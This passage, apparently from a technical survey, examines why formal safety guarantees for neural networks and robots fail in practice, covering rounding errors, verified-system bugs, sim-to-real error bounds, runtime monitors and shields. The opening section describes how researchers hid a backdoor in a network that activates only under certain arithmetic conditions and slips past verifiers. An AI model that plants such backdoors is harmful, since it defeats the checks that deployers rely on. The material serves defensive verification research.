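Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a *backdoor* in a network, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, which here depended on the computer running the network. They added small sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of operations, and used those results to switch the network's behaviour. One network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the backdoor was active.

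They then ran eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on 100 test images. A set-up passed only if it certified none of the images.

| Trigger | Verifier set-ups that failed | Where the backdoor became active |
|---|---|---|
| Different precision from the verifier's | 10 of 10 | at that precision |
| Order of operations, easy to detect | 0 of 10 | 5 of 8 computing environments |
| Order of operations, harder | 6 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
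| Order of operations, hardest | 10 of 10 | none of 8 |

The environments differed in software library, type of processor and the number of images processed at once. On one graphics processor, the "easy" backdoor was active when the network processed one image at a time and inactive when it processed ten together. An engineer who tested the network in batches of ten and deployed it on single images would have missed the backdoor.

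The hardest backdoor did not activate in any tested environment, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still find it, because it is hard to list every order of operations that a complex computer might use.

An accidental failure of this size seems much less likely. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, his search of the test images found no false certificates at the usual distances, only at distances of about two millionths or less. He then changed the weights of the digit network so that large numbers cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors on a computer. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the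 approved images, Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. He found 204 and 370 such cases, respectively, for similarly altered networks trained on images of clothing and on colour photographs.

Rounding matters most when someone else supplies the network and might have tampered with it. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't detect the tampering, because its calculations are almost the same with or without it.

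### How verifiers have responded

Murray's remedy resembles enlarging the forbidden region. His method calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs for any image within the stated distance, and certifies an image only if its score leads by enough to cover that movement as well. Each check takes milliseconds. The method lost few certificates on most of his networks, though more on the colour photographs. He proved the theory in a proof checker, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

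Szász and colleagues show that if a known computer always performs the operations in the same order, a verifier can obtain correct bounds by exactly matching that order and the computer's precision. They offer no solution for computers whose order varies. Jia and Rinard suggest instead restricting the network to coarse steps so that every implementation rounds to the same answer. Verification and training methods for such networks are less developed.

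*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates each network into a specific C program and checks that program. It notes that the tools in the annual neural network verification competition are supposed to reason about real numbers, so their "safe" verdicts don't necessarily apply to the C version.

The competition's organisers also have to deal with rounding when they decide whether a claimed counterexample is genuine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth. But this meant that one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input that violated only the loosened version.

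*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rule, which requires the input to meet the original conditions exactly. The organisers run the input on one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that claimed the opposite. They acknowledge that no answer in these borderline cases is independent of the implementation.

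### Bugs in formally verified systems

Proofs about software can leave out more than rounding. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of data on several servers. The team read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, and found 16 bugs in all.

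| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | Chapar applied an update again when the network duplicated a packet |
| Specification | 2 | a check in Chapar tested the wrong value and so always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is a success for verification. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among one year's reports for four widely used unverified systems. They caution against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

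Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi assumed that a disk write either finishes or doesn't happen, but a crash can leave it half done. Verdi's proof also did not cover memory use, and a function generated from its verified code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

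Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Verdi and Chapar had proofs of safety only, and a stopped server doesn't violate safety because it gives no wrong answers. The proofs therefore don't guarantee that servers keep running, which is a major gap for systems meant to remain available.

The developers confirmed every problem that Fonseca and colleagues reported, but did not accept that all of them were bugs. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, and suggested ways to ensure that it does. IronFleet's developers disputed one case. Fonseca and colleagues had changed seven lines to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that their definition of correctness did not include this protection,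 and they documented this in a comment.

The weak points were easy to locate because the code and specifications at the edge of the verified part usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny share of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this edge that duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and checked whether the verifier rejected incorrect programs. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

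## Measuring the gap from real data

A proof that allows for simulator error requires a bound on that error. Engineers can measure the error by starting the simulator and the real system in the same state, giving both the same input and comparing the results. A finite number of comparisons can't establish the largest possible error, but a random sample can support a bound that holds with a stated probability.

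### From paired steps to a bound

Akella and colleagues measured the gap on real robots, both a four-legged one and small wheeled ones in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. They modeled both kinds as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading and responds immediately to commands.

For each comparison in the Robotarium, the robot drove to within 10 cm of a random point, and a program recorded its state. The program then commanded a random forward speed and turning speed. After one step of 0.033 seconds, it measured the difference between the robot's actual state and the model's prediction. The robot continued with the same command for about another 1.6 seconds so that the next comparison would start from an unrelated place. For the four-legged robot, each comparison covered 0.1 seconds.

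The bound is the largest difference in the sample. This is a basic case of *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a requirement on infinitely many cases with the same requirement on a random sample of them. Let $c$ be the level that a share $\epsilon$ of all differences exceed. The largest of $N$ sampled differences falls below $c$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $(1-\epsilon)^N$. The bound therefore covers at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of all differences with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, the same formula as for a series of safe simulated runs.

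Akella and colleagues used 600 comparisons in the Robotarium. Since $0.995^{600}$ is about 0.05, they could be 95% confident that their bound covered at least 99.5% of comparisons. The bound was 0.198, which has no unit because it combines position in metres with heading in radians. Another 1,800 comparisons were consistent with the stated coverage. For the four-legged robot they made only 100 comparisons, enough for 97% coverage at the same confidence.

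The team then enlarged the model by adding a random disturbance at every step, drawn uniformly from all those within the bound. They tested controllers on this enlarged model in random layouts of obstacles and goals, and counted a run as safe if the robot went 200 steps without crashing. The Robotarium layouts had ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones. A controller passed if the team could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs were safe. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each machine, which makes a lucky pass more likely, but another 20,000 simulated runs confirmed the result for the ones they chose.

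Finally, they ran the chosen controllers on the real machines without further tuning. All 40 runs in the Robotarium and all 10 with the four-legged robot succeeded.

### From one step to a whole run

The 99.5% coverage applies to a single step. If each of 200 steps independently has a 99.5% chance of staying within the bound, the whole run does so with probability $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. For the four-legged robot, with 97% coverage per step, the probability is $0.97^{200}$, or about 0.2%. Without independence, the whole run has no guarantee, because the steps that exceed the bound could be spread so that every run contains one.

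A step outside the bound does not necessarily cause a crash, so the real success rate can be far higher than 37%. But the enlarged model does not describe a run that contains such a step, so the simulated tests give no guarantee about that run. Covering 99% of 200-step runs would require that no more than about one step in 20,000 fall outside the bound. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 comparisons.

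The comparisons also need to come from situations the controller will face. Akella and colleagues sampled random places and commands, while the finished controller steers around obstacles and may turn sharply much more often. If the bound fails mainly in sharp turns, it will fail more often in use than estimated.

A controller can change the behaviour an engineer has measured. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a car whose driving affects how a pedestrian moves. Error bounds calibrated only once fell below their intended 90% coverage as the car's policy changed. A method that accounted for the effect of each policy update maintained that coverage.

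Drawing the disturbances at random is a further weakness. The measurement shows that the real state usually lands within the bound, but not that the errors are spread evenly inside it. Without course corrections, the robot in the earlier example, which drifts sideways by up to 1 cm per step, would typically be about 8 cm off after 200 steps if the drift were random and even in both directions. If a worn wheel pulled it 1 cm to the left at every step, it would be 2 m off. Both cases satisfy the same one-step bound, but a test with random disturbances would almost never produce the second.

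A worst-case test would not have been possible with the Robotarium bound. The robots drive at most 6.6 mm per step (0.2 m/s), while a disturbance of 0.198 that affects only position moves a robot 19.8 cm. If every disturbance pushed a robot towards the nearest obstacle, no controller could avoid a crash.

### How much a run of successes can rule out

The successful runs on real machines are evidence that does not depend on the model, but there were few. As with the sampled comparisons, $n$ independent successes rule out a failure rate $p$ at 95% confidence only if $(1-p)^n$ is below 5%.

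| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 40 | above 7.2% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

The 40 runs in the Robotarium are consistent with the simulated result of at least 99% safe runs, but they are weak evidence for it. A controller that fails in 5% of runs would complete 40 in a row without a failure about 13% of the time.

Better statistics cannot get around this limit. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a method in which an imaginary gambler bets against each possible failure rate. The engineer rejects a rate once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold. Simulators help to choose the bets, but only real trials determine whether they win, so the result is valid however bad the simulators are. In their experiments, the range of possible values was about half as wide as with other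 methods.

But the gambler can't bet more money than they have, so a safe run can multiply the money by at most $1/(1-p)$ in a bet against a failure rate of $p$. After $n$ safe runs, the total growth is at most a factor of $1/(1-p)^n$, which reaches 20 when $(1-p)^n$ falls to 5%. This is the limit in the table, so 40 successes could not rule out a failure rate of 5% even with a perfect simulator.

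### Bounds that depend on the state and the input

A single bound for all situations has to be as large as the largest error. The bound that Sangeerth and colleagues used for their pendulum varies with the state and the input. To estimate this *simulation-gap function*, they first cover the possible states with a grid, so that every state is within $\epsilon$ of a grid point. From each grid point, they run a textbook model and a more detailed simulator for one step with every available input. They then fit a simple function that is as low as possible while lying above all the measured differences between the two results.

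States between the grid points need an extra allowance of $L\epsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the differences and the fitted function can change between states. A finer grid reduces $\epsilon$ and therefore this allowance. For the pendulum, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the error in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056 radians per second.

Sangeerth and colleagues say the result has "100% correctness guarantees". That would be right if they knew $L$, but they estimate it from data. An estimate from finitely many points can miss a sudden change, such as when a wheel touches a kerb.

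The method also assumed that the simulator always gives the same next state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, the same team ran one of these controllers 1,000 times from a single starting state in Gazebo, a robot simulator with random variation. The simulated robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot, hit an obstacle in 44 runs. A new controller designed to account for this randomness had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

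The theory behind the new controller guarantees less than this. Its bound covers only the average next state, which the team estimated by repeating each step 1,000 times. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the next state has a variance of at most $M$, the average of $n$ repeats is wrong by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(n\delta^2)$. The team estimated $M$ from data and made it several times larger for safety. More repeats make the average more certain but do not reduce the spread of individual runs around it, which the bound does not include.

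The paper acknowledges that its guarantee covers only the expected, or average, trajectory and leaves individual trajectories to future work. If half the runs hit a wall on the left and the other half hit one on the right, the average trajectory still goes safely down the middle. The 1,000 runs without a collision are separate evidence, and they rule out collision rates above about 0.3% from that one starting state.

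The published numbers for the TurtleBot also raise doubts. The paper gives a probability of 95.95% for its guarantee, but putting its printed variances, tolerances and number of repeats into the formula gives about 57%, so at least one of the printed values must be wrong. The calculation also treats each state and input separately, although the controller relies on the bound holding for all of them at once. Finally, the bound allows a position error of about 11 cm in a step during which the robot can drive only 1 cm, so no controller could cope with the worst case, as with the Robotarium figure.

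Both papers compare a textbook model with a better simulator, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. The difference between the model and a real robot can be as large as the measured gap plus the unmeasured gap between the simulator and the robot. Measuring that second gap in the same way would take far longer. Although a simulator can start in any state immediately, collecting the TurtleBot data took almost nine hours. A real robot would have to travel to every grid point, and for the newer method it would have to return to each one 1,000 times for every input.

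### Enlarging the region where a policy passes

An alternative to measuring the gap is to try to make a policy safe from such a wide range of starting states that moderate errors do not matter. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, by Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, describes one such training method. The method starts with a small region of states in which a simple controller is provably safe for a linear model. It trains a neural network on that region and tests it in simulation from random starting states. If the network fails, the failed cases become training data and the test restarts. If it passes, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process.

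A policy passes if tests establish with 99% confidence that at most 1% of its runs break a safety limit or fall short of a minimum score. This takes 459 successful runs in a row. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the original one for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a drone with four rotors. The cart's state has four dimensions and the drone's has twelve, so if these figures refer to volume, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis.

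The team then tested the final policies on a real cart and a real drone, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The policies completed their tasks, while the original controller failed on the drone when the fan was on. Policies trained with noise added to their observations and actions also moved more smoothly than those trained without it.

But policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same statistical test on the smaller region, did much worse. The one trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart and pole. Neither of the first-stage drone policies completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. A policy can be at least 99% safe in one simulator and fail outright elsewhere, because the test does not measure how that simulator differs from the system where the policy is later run.

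The paper suggests judging whether a policy is ready for a real machine by the size of its verified region. This is plausible, since a model error that pushes a robot out of a small region may leave it inside a larger one. But the evidence comes from a few policies on two machines, and the policies with larger regions had also trained for longer.

### Calibrating on whole runs

*Conformal prediction* can bound the error over a whole run without first bounding each step. The engineer records $n$ complete runs of the real system with the policy in control. Each run's score is the largest difference between prediction and reality at any step. To cover 95% of future runs, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, as the bound. With 99 runs, this is the 95th smallest score. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places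 in the combined ranking, so its score has at least a 95% chance of being within the bound.

This works for any distribution of errors, but the runs must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The 95% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, so a particular set of 99 runs may give a bound that is too small. To get a bound that covers 99% of runs with 95% confidence, the engineer can take the largest score from 299 runs, by the same reasoning as for single steps.

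Those 299 runs of 200 steps contain 59,800 steps, almost as many as the 60,000 single-step comparisons needed for the same coverage, so calibrating on whole runs saves no time on the robot. Its advantages are that the data come from states the policy actually visits and that errors at different steps can depend on one another in any way.

A bound on the error over whole runs leads directly to a safety claim. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) estimates the distribution of distances between whole trajectories of two random systems, and shows that if the distances are small, a requirement that one system meets carries over almost unchanged to the other. For example, if 95% of real runs stay within 20 cm of their predicted paths, and every predicted path stays more than 20 cm from the obstacles, then at least 95% of real runs avoid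 the obstacles.

Held-out tests suggest the coverage is reliable when the assumptions hold. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) calibrated bounds on how far small changes in camera position could alter a robot policy's actions, using the worst deviation from each of 200 starting situations. The bounds held in 99 or 100 of 100 new situations.

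Choosing a plan because its prediction looks good can break the exchangeability assumption. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) apply whole-run calibration to a system that parks simulated vehicles using camera images. The system predicts the path for each candidate plan, surrounds it with a margin based on the calibrated error, and rejects the plan if the margin touches an obstacle. The vehicles never broke a safety limit in 288 trials, while a version without these checks broke one in 34% of trials with a tractor and trailer. But the coverage applies to a plan drawn in the same way as the calibration runs, and the planner examines many plans and may favour those whose prediction errors make them look better than they are. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the chosen plan to satisfy exchangeability too.

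A hardware test of an error bound is informative only if the bound is tight enough that the measured error could plausibly exceed it. Hirano and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, calculated how far a drone with flapping wings might stray from a circular course. They calibrated a bound on the error of a single step and divided the permitted failure probability among all the steps. They then bounded the total deviation using the controller's tendency to shrink old errors. The measured error stayed below the bound in every reported flight. However, one part of the bound is about 0.94, in a measure that combines position in metres with orientation, and the circle had a radius of 0.5 m. A drone that hovered at the centre of the circle would be only 0.5 m from its intended position, so these flights provide little evidence of how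 accurate the bound is.

The calibration data for that bound also came from a learned model of the drone, not from the drone. How much this matters depends on how accurate the model is, and results from another field show that an inaccurate model can cause serious problems.

### Calibrating in the simulator

Spacecraft that approach a satellite may need to estimate its orientation from camera images, but engineers rarely have real images of it in orbit with known orientations. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained neural networks for this task on computer-generated images. He used conformal prediction to put an error margin around each estimate, calibrated to contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The margins kept that coverage on new computer-generated images. He then tested the margins on photographs of a physical model of the satellite.

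| Test images | Margins that contained the true orientation |
|---|---|
| Computer-generated | about 90% |
| Photographs in diffuse light | 21–38% |
| Photographs in harsh, direct light | 9–15% |

The ranges cover networks trained in different ways. The distances to the satellite were similar in all three sets, so the difference came from how the images looked. The image generator did not reproduce the bright reflections, hard shadows and overexposed areas that real light creates on foil and metal.

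*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains that the margins keep a plausible size and shape on real images, so nothing in the output shows that they are too small. Recalibrating on labelled real images would fix this, but such images are not available in orbit.

Dolgov's networks were deliberately simple, and his results concern errors in perception, not in a simulator's model of motion. But the reason for the failure is general. Conformal prediction works for any shape of error distribution, but it requires the calibration errors and the future errors to come from the same distribution, so calibrating in a simulator measures how well a method predicts the simulator.

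### Why a measured gap expires

Even a bound measured on the real system describes that system only as it was at the time. Tyres wear, batteries age and joints loosen, and some changes are much faster. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when a robot policy should hand over to a fallback policy, warns that force sensors can lose their calibration during a session of several hours. Hirano and Tsukamoto note that worn hardware or unusually large disturbances could invalidate their guarantee.

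Drift violates exchangeability because later runs tend to have larger errors, so the order of the runs carries information. More data does not help if the data are old. Ten thousand runs from last year may give a precise estimate of a gap that has since changed.

Confirming an old bound with new measurements takes about as much work as establishing it did. If 14 new runs all stay within the bound, an engineer can be 95% confident that it still covers at least 80% of runs. Confirming 99% coverage takes 299 new runs, and the robot continues to wear during them.

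## Checking the model's assumptions while the system runs

Measurements taken before a robot enters service can't show that its brakes still work today. A *runtime monitor* checks during operation that the real system still behaves as the proof assumed. It has to establish only that the model fits the step the system has just taken, not that the model is right everywhere.

### From a proved model to a monitor

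*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive such a monitor from a model proved safe. Its running example is a water tank that must never overflow. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller measures the water level $x$ and sets the flow $f$, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. If $f$ never exceeds $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the maximum level, the water can't rise above $m$ before the controller runs again.

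The proof assumes that the controller keeps to this limit, that the flow alone changes the level, and that the controller is never late. The monitor turns these assumptions into a condition on two consecutive measurements. Suppose the level was $x$, and after $t^+$ seconds with flow $f^+$ it is $x^+$. The step fits the model if

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon,$$

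and neither level is negative. If every step passes, the model could have gone through the same measured states, so the proof covers them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at run time by plugging in measurements.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives the condition that the monitor checks and proves that the model allows any step that passes. For the controller of a ground robot, this took 23 seconds and produced a formula with 108 operations. Evaluating the formula while the robot runs takes only simple arithmetic. To guard against rounding errors, the monitor calculates with intervals that contain the exact values.

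Mitsch and Platzer did not prove that the translation from formula to machine code was correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) produced verified executable programs from verified models and tested the controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining run-time check is whether the physical model accurately describes the real system.

It might seem simpler to monitor the safety property itself, but a check that $x \le m$ fails only after the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex uses three earlier checks:

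- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valves.
- The *model monitor* checks whether the measured result of the last step fits the model.
- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a command would remain safe until the next check even if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

If any of them fails, a fallback action replaces the controller's command.

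Mitsch and Platzer tested the first two monitors on a simulated water tank with a maximum level of 1 and a check every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose too high a flow, and the controller monitor caught it at once. From 12 seconds an unmodelled inflow raised the level by an extra 0.05 per second. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, when the water was 0.1 higher than predicted. The fallback kept the tank from overflowing, but only because the disturbance was small. If the controller had been filling the tank exactly to its maximum, the water would have overflowed before the alarm.

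### What remains guaranteed after a violation

When the model monitor's check fails, the original proof no longer applies, because the system has behaved in a way the model doesn't allow. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system is still safe at that moment if its last command passed the prediction monitor. In the tank example, a prediction monitor that allowed for an extra inflow of 0.05 per second would have rejected any command expected to bring the level above 0.9.

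This guarantee, and safety after the alarm, depend on several assumptions:

- The real system stays within the stated deviation from the model, including between measurements.
- Checks are at most $\varepsilon$ apart.
- The sensors are accurate, or their errors stay within limits that the model includes.
- The fallback starts in time and works despite the deviation.

The last assumption, that the fallback will work, is easy to overlook. The fallback usually comes from the controller that was safe in the model, and the alarm has just shown that the model is wrong. If the water is rising because the drain is blocked, a fallback that opens the drain won't help. When the deviation from the model has no known limit, Mitsch and Platzer's method only tries to reduce the danger as early as possible, and doesn't guarantee safety.

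### How far a car travels before the alarm

Suppose the car from the earlier examples is travelling at 10 m/s when it starts braking fully 8 m from an obstacle. The model predicts a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the worn brakes give 6 m/s². A monitor compares the measured loss of speed with the predicted loss.

Each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 m/s, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by up to 0.4 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor ignores any measured shortfall of up to 0.4 m/s. The real shortfall grows by 2 m/s every second, but sensor errors can make the measured shortfall up to 0.4 m/s smaller. The alarm is therefore certain only when the real shortfall passes 0.8 m/s, which takes 0.4 seconds. In general, if each reading can be wrong by $u$ and the deceleration is too low by $\Delta a$, detection can take up to $4u/\Delta a$ seconds.

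| Time since braking began | Distance used | Distance left | Deceleration now needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 8.00 m | 6.3 m/s² |
| 0.4 s | 3.52 m | 4.48 m | 6.4 m/s² |
| 0.7 s | 5.53 m | 2.47 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 7.00 m | 1.00 m | 8.0 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 7.68 m | 0.32 m | 12.3 m/s² |

The worn brakes can't provide enough deceleration in any row, so even an instant alarm doesn't help if the only fallback is to keep braking. Suppose the car also has an emergency brake that takes 0.3 seconds to engage and raises the deceleration to 7 m/s². If the alarm comes at 0.4 seconds, this brake engages at 0.7 seconds and the car stops about 7 cm short of the obstacle. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the alarm may not come until 1 second. The emergency brake then engages when the car is 7 cm from the obstacle, and the car hits it.

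A car without an emergency brake has to test its brakes earlier, while it could still stop with the weakest brakes it might have. At 10 m/s, it needs 10 m to stop if its brakes might give only 5 m/s². The engineer therefore still needs a limit on how weak the brakes can be, just as in a proof that covers a range of braking strengths. With the monitor, though, the car needs the extra distance only until a test shows that its brakes are stronger than this limit.

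### False alarms and blind spots

A lower alarm threshold would detect worn brakes sooner, but sensor noise would then trigger more false alarms. These can be dangerous too, since an unnecessary emergency stop may cause a collision on a busy road.

The tank's condition $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ would fail on almost every real measurement, because no sensor or valve is exact. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the expected errors to the model and prove it safe again. If the measured level $x_s$ can be wrong by $u$, the real flow can be $d$ times the commanded flow, and the clock can run slow by a fraction $c$, the highest permitted flow becomes

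$$\frac{(m-x_s-u)(1-c)}{d\,\varepsilon}.$$

For a half-full tank with $m = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the limit without errors is 0.25. With $u = 0.05$, $d = 1.1$ and $c = 0.05$, the limit is 0.19, so the tank fills more slowly but there are fewer false alarms.

Error bounds estimated from data can trigger too many alarms when used as alarm thresholds. Akella and colleagues' bound for small wheeled robots covered the error in at least 99.5% of steps, each 0.033 seconds long. If the error exceeded the bound in the other 0.5%, a monitor using that bound would raise an alarm every 6.6 seconds on average.

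A monitor can also miss a real danger if it interprets its sensor readings using the same wrong assumption as the simulator. Suppose the simulator assumes that the wheels never slide, and the monitor calculates the car's speed from the rotation of its wheels. If the wheels lock on ice, the monitor calculates a speed of zero while the car is still sliding. An accelerometer would reveal the error because it measures deceleration whether or not the wheels grip. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the whole state, but the guarantee still depends on correct assumptions about the sensors.

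Even perfect sensors don't help with something the model leaves out. ModelPlex deliberately ignores quantities that don't appear in the model or its safety property, such as the temperature of the water. Similarly, a car's monitor may confirm that the car is braking as predicted for one pedestrian while a second, who isn't in the model, steps into the road.

### Simplex and the choice of fallback

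The *Simplex architecture* is an older way to combine an unverified controller with a fallback. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a check that selects between them. The check accepts any command from the complex controller that would leave the system within the simple controller's stability margin, and rejects the rest.

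Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so it needs a fallback that can fly it. Long experience with the 747 also provides evidence for the fallback that doesn't depend on a model of the 777, although the two aircraft differ.

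The arrangement works only if faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, and if the simple one always runs on time. It also depends on a correct model of the machine. If the simple controller applies full braking and the real brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the check can pass when the car no longer has enough room to stop.

Mitsch and Platzer say that Simplex and similar methods assume that the machine follows its model perfectly, whereas ModelPlex also tests that assumption. The two can be combined by having a ModelPlex alarm trigger the switch to the simple controller, but that controller must still work when the model is wrong.

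### How a shield inherits the errors of its model

A shield restricts a learning agent's actions during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. One gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step. The other lets the agent choose freely but substitutes a permitted action if the choice is dangerous.

A program decides which actions to permit by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In this game, the environment may do anything that a simplified model, called the *abstraction*, allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the environment does.

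One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. In the abstraction, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least 3 seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres may flow in before the valve can close. Suppose the real pipe delivers 3 litres per second. The shield's calculation is correct only for the inflow in the abstraction, so it would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres. The tank would then receive 9 litres before the valve could close and, if no water flowed out, would overflow.

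If an observation contradicts the abstraction, the shield may stop protecting the tank altogether. The game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", in which the shield has won and permits every action. They define it this way because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. They also note that reaching this state proves the abstraction wrong, so an engineer could use it as an alarm that triggers a fallback.

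Recent tools make shields easier to build but don't remove this dependence. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the shield's model from a simulated grid world with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. This avoids mistakes in copying the simulator's rules by hand. But if the simulator represents a real machine, the shield will have the simulator's errors, and perhaps nobody has read the model. In one of the tool's test worlds, an opponent chases the agent. The shield guards against the opponent's worst possible moves, which covers any strategy the opponent might use but not a move that the simulator leaves out.

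### Learning when the model may be wrong

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses ModelPlex to restrict a learning agent. While the model monitor passes, the agent chooses only among actions proven safe. When the monitor fails, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer some actions over others.

They tested this in a simple simulation in which a car learns to follow another car. In one version, the model was accurate. In another, there was a 5% chance of an unmodelled shift of 2 units in the distance between the cars. After 100,000 training steps, they tried the learned policies from 12,848 starting states:

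| Model and learner | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate, unmonitored | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With shifts, monitored | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With shifts, unmonitored | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitor prevented nearly all crashes, but the monitored car lost the other car from 96% of starting states. According to the paper's text, monitoring reduced such failures, but the paper's table shows the opposite. The comparison also overstates the monitor's benefit, because the unmonitored learner had learned very little and still crashed from 82% of starting states.

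The monitored policies crashed from 3 starting states when the disturbance was set to 5%, from 18 at 25%, and from 41 at 50%. Fulton and Platzer then rewarded the agent for returning to situations that the model describes, which reduced these counts to 2, 16 and 34. This is encouraging, but no theorem guarantees safety while the agent is in situations the model does not describe.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) instead starts with several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. If one of the models is accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, because observations never contradict that model and every action the agent takes is safe in it.

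Suppose a car's brakes slow it at either 6 or 8 m/s², and the agent doesn't know which. At 10 m/s, it must at first brake by the time it is 8.33 m from an obstacle. Braking shows which model is right, and if it is the 8 m/s² model, the agent can later wait until it is 6.25 m away. In one version of the method, the agent chooses safe actions to tell the models apart. If every wrong model can always be tested safely, the agent eventually discards them all with probability 1.

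In another simulated car-following task, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. The set of models included the correct factor, so the experiment did not test what happens when every model is wrong.

The method also requires that the agent always have an action that is safe in every remaining model. A moving car whose steering might be reversed may have no such action on a narrow bridge, because turning the wheel either way could take it over the edge.

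If every model is wrong, the theorem guarantees nothing. The agent may crash before any observation reveals the error. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe in every remaining model, so once the agent has discarded every model, the algorithm permits all actions. A real machine would need a fallback for this case, and engineers would have to justify it without relying on any of the discarded models.

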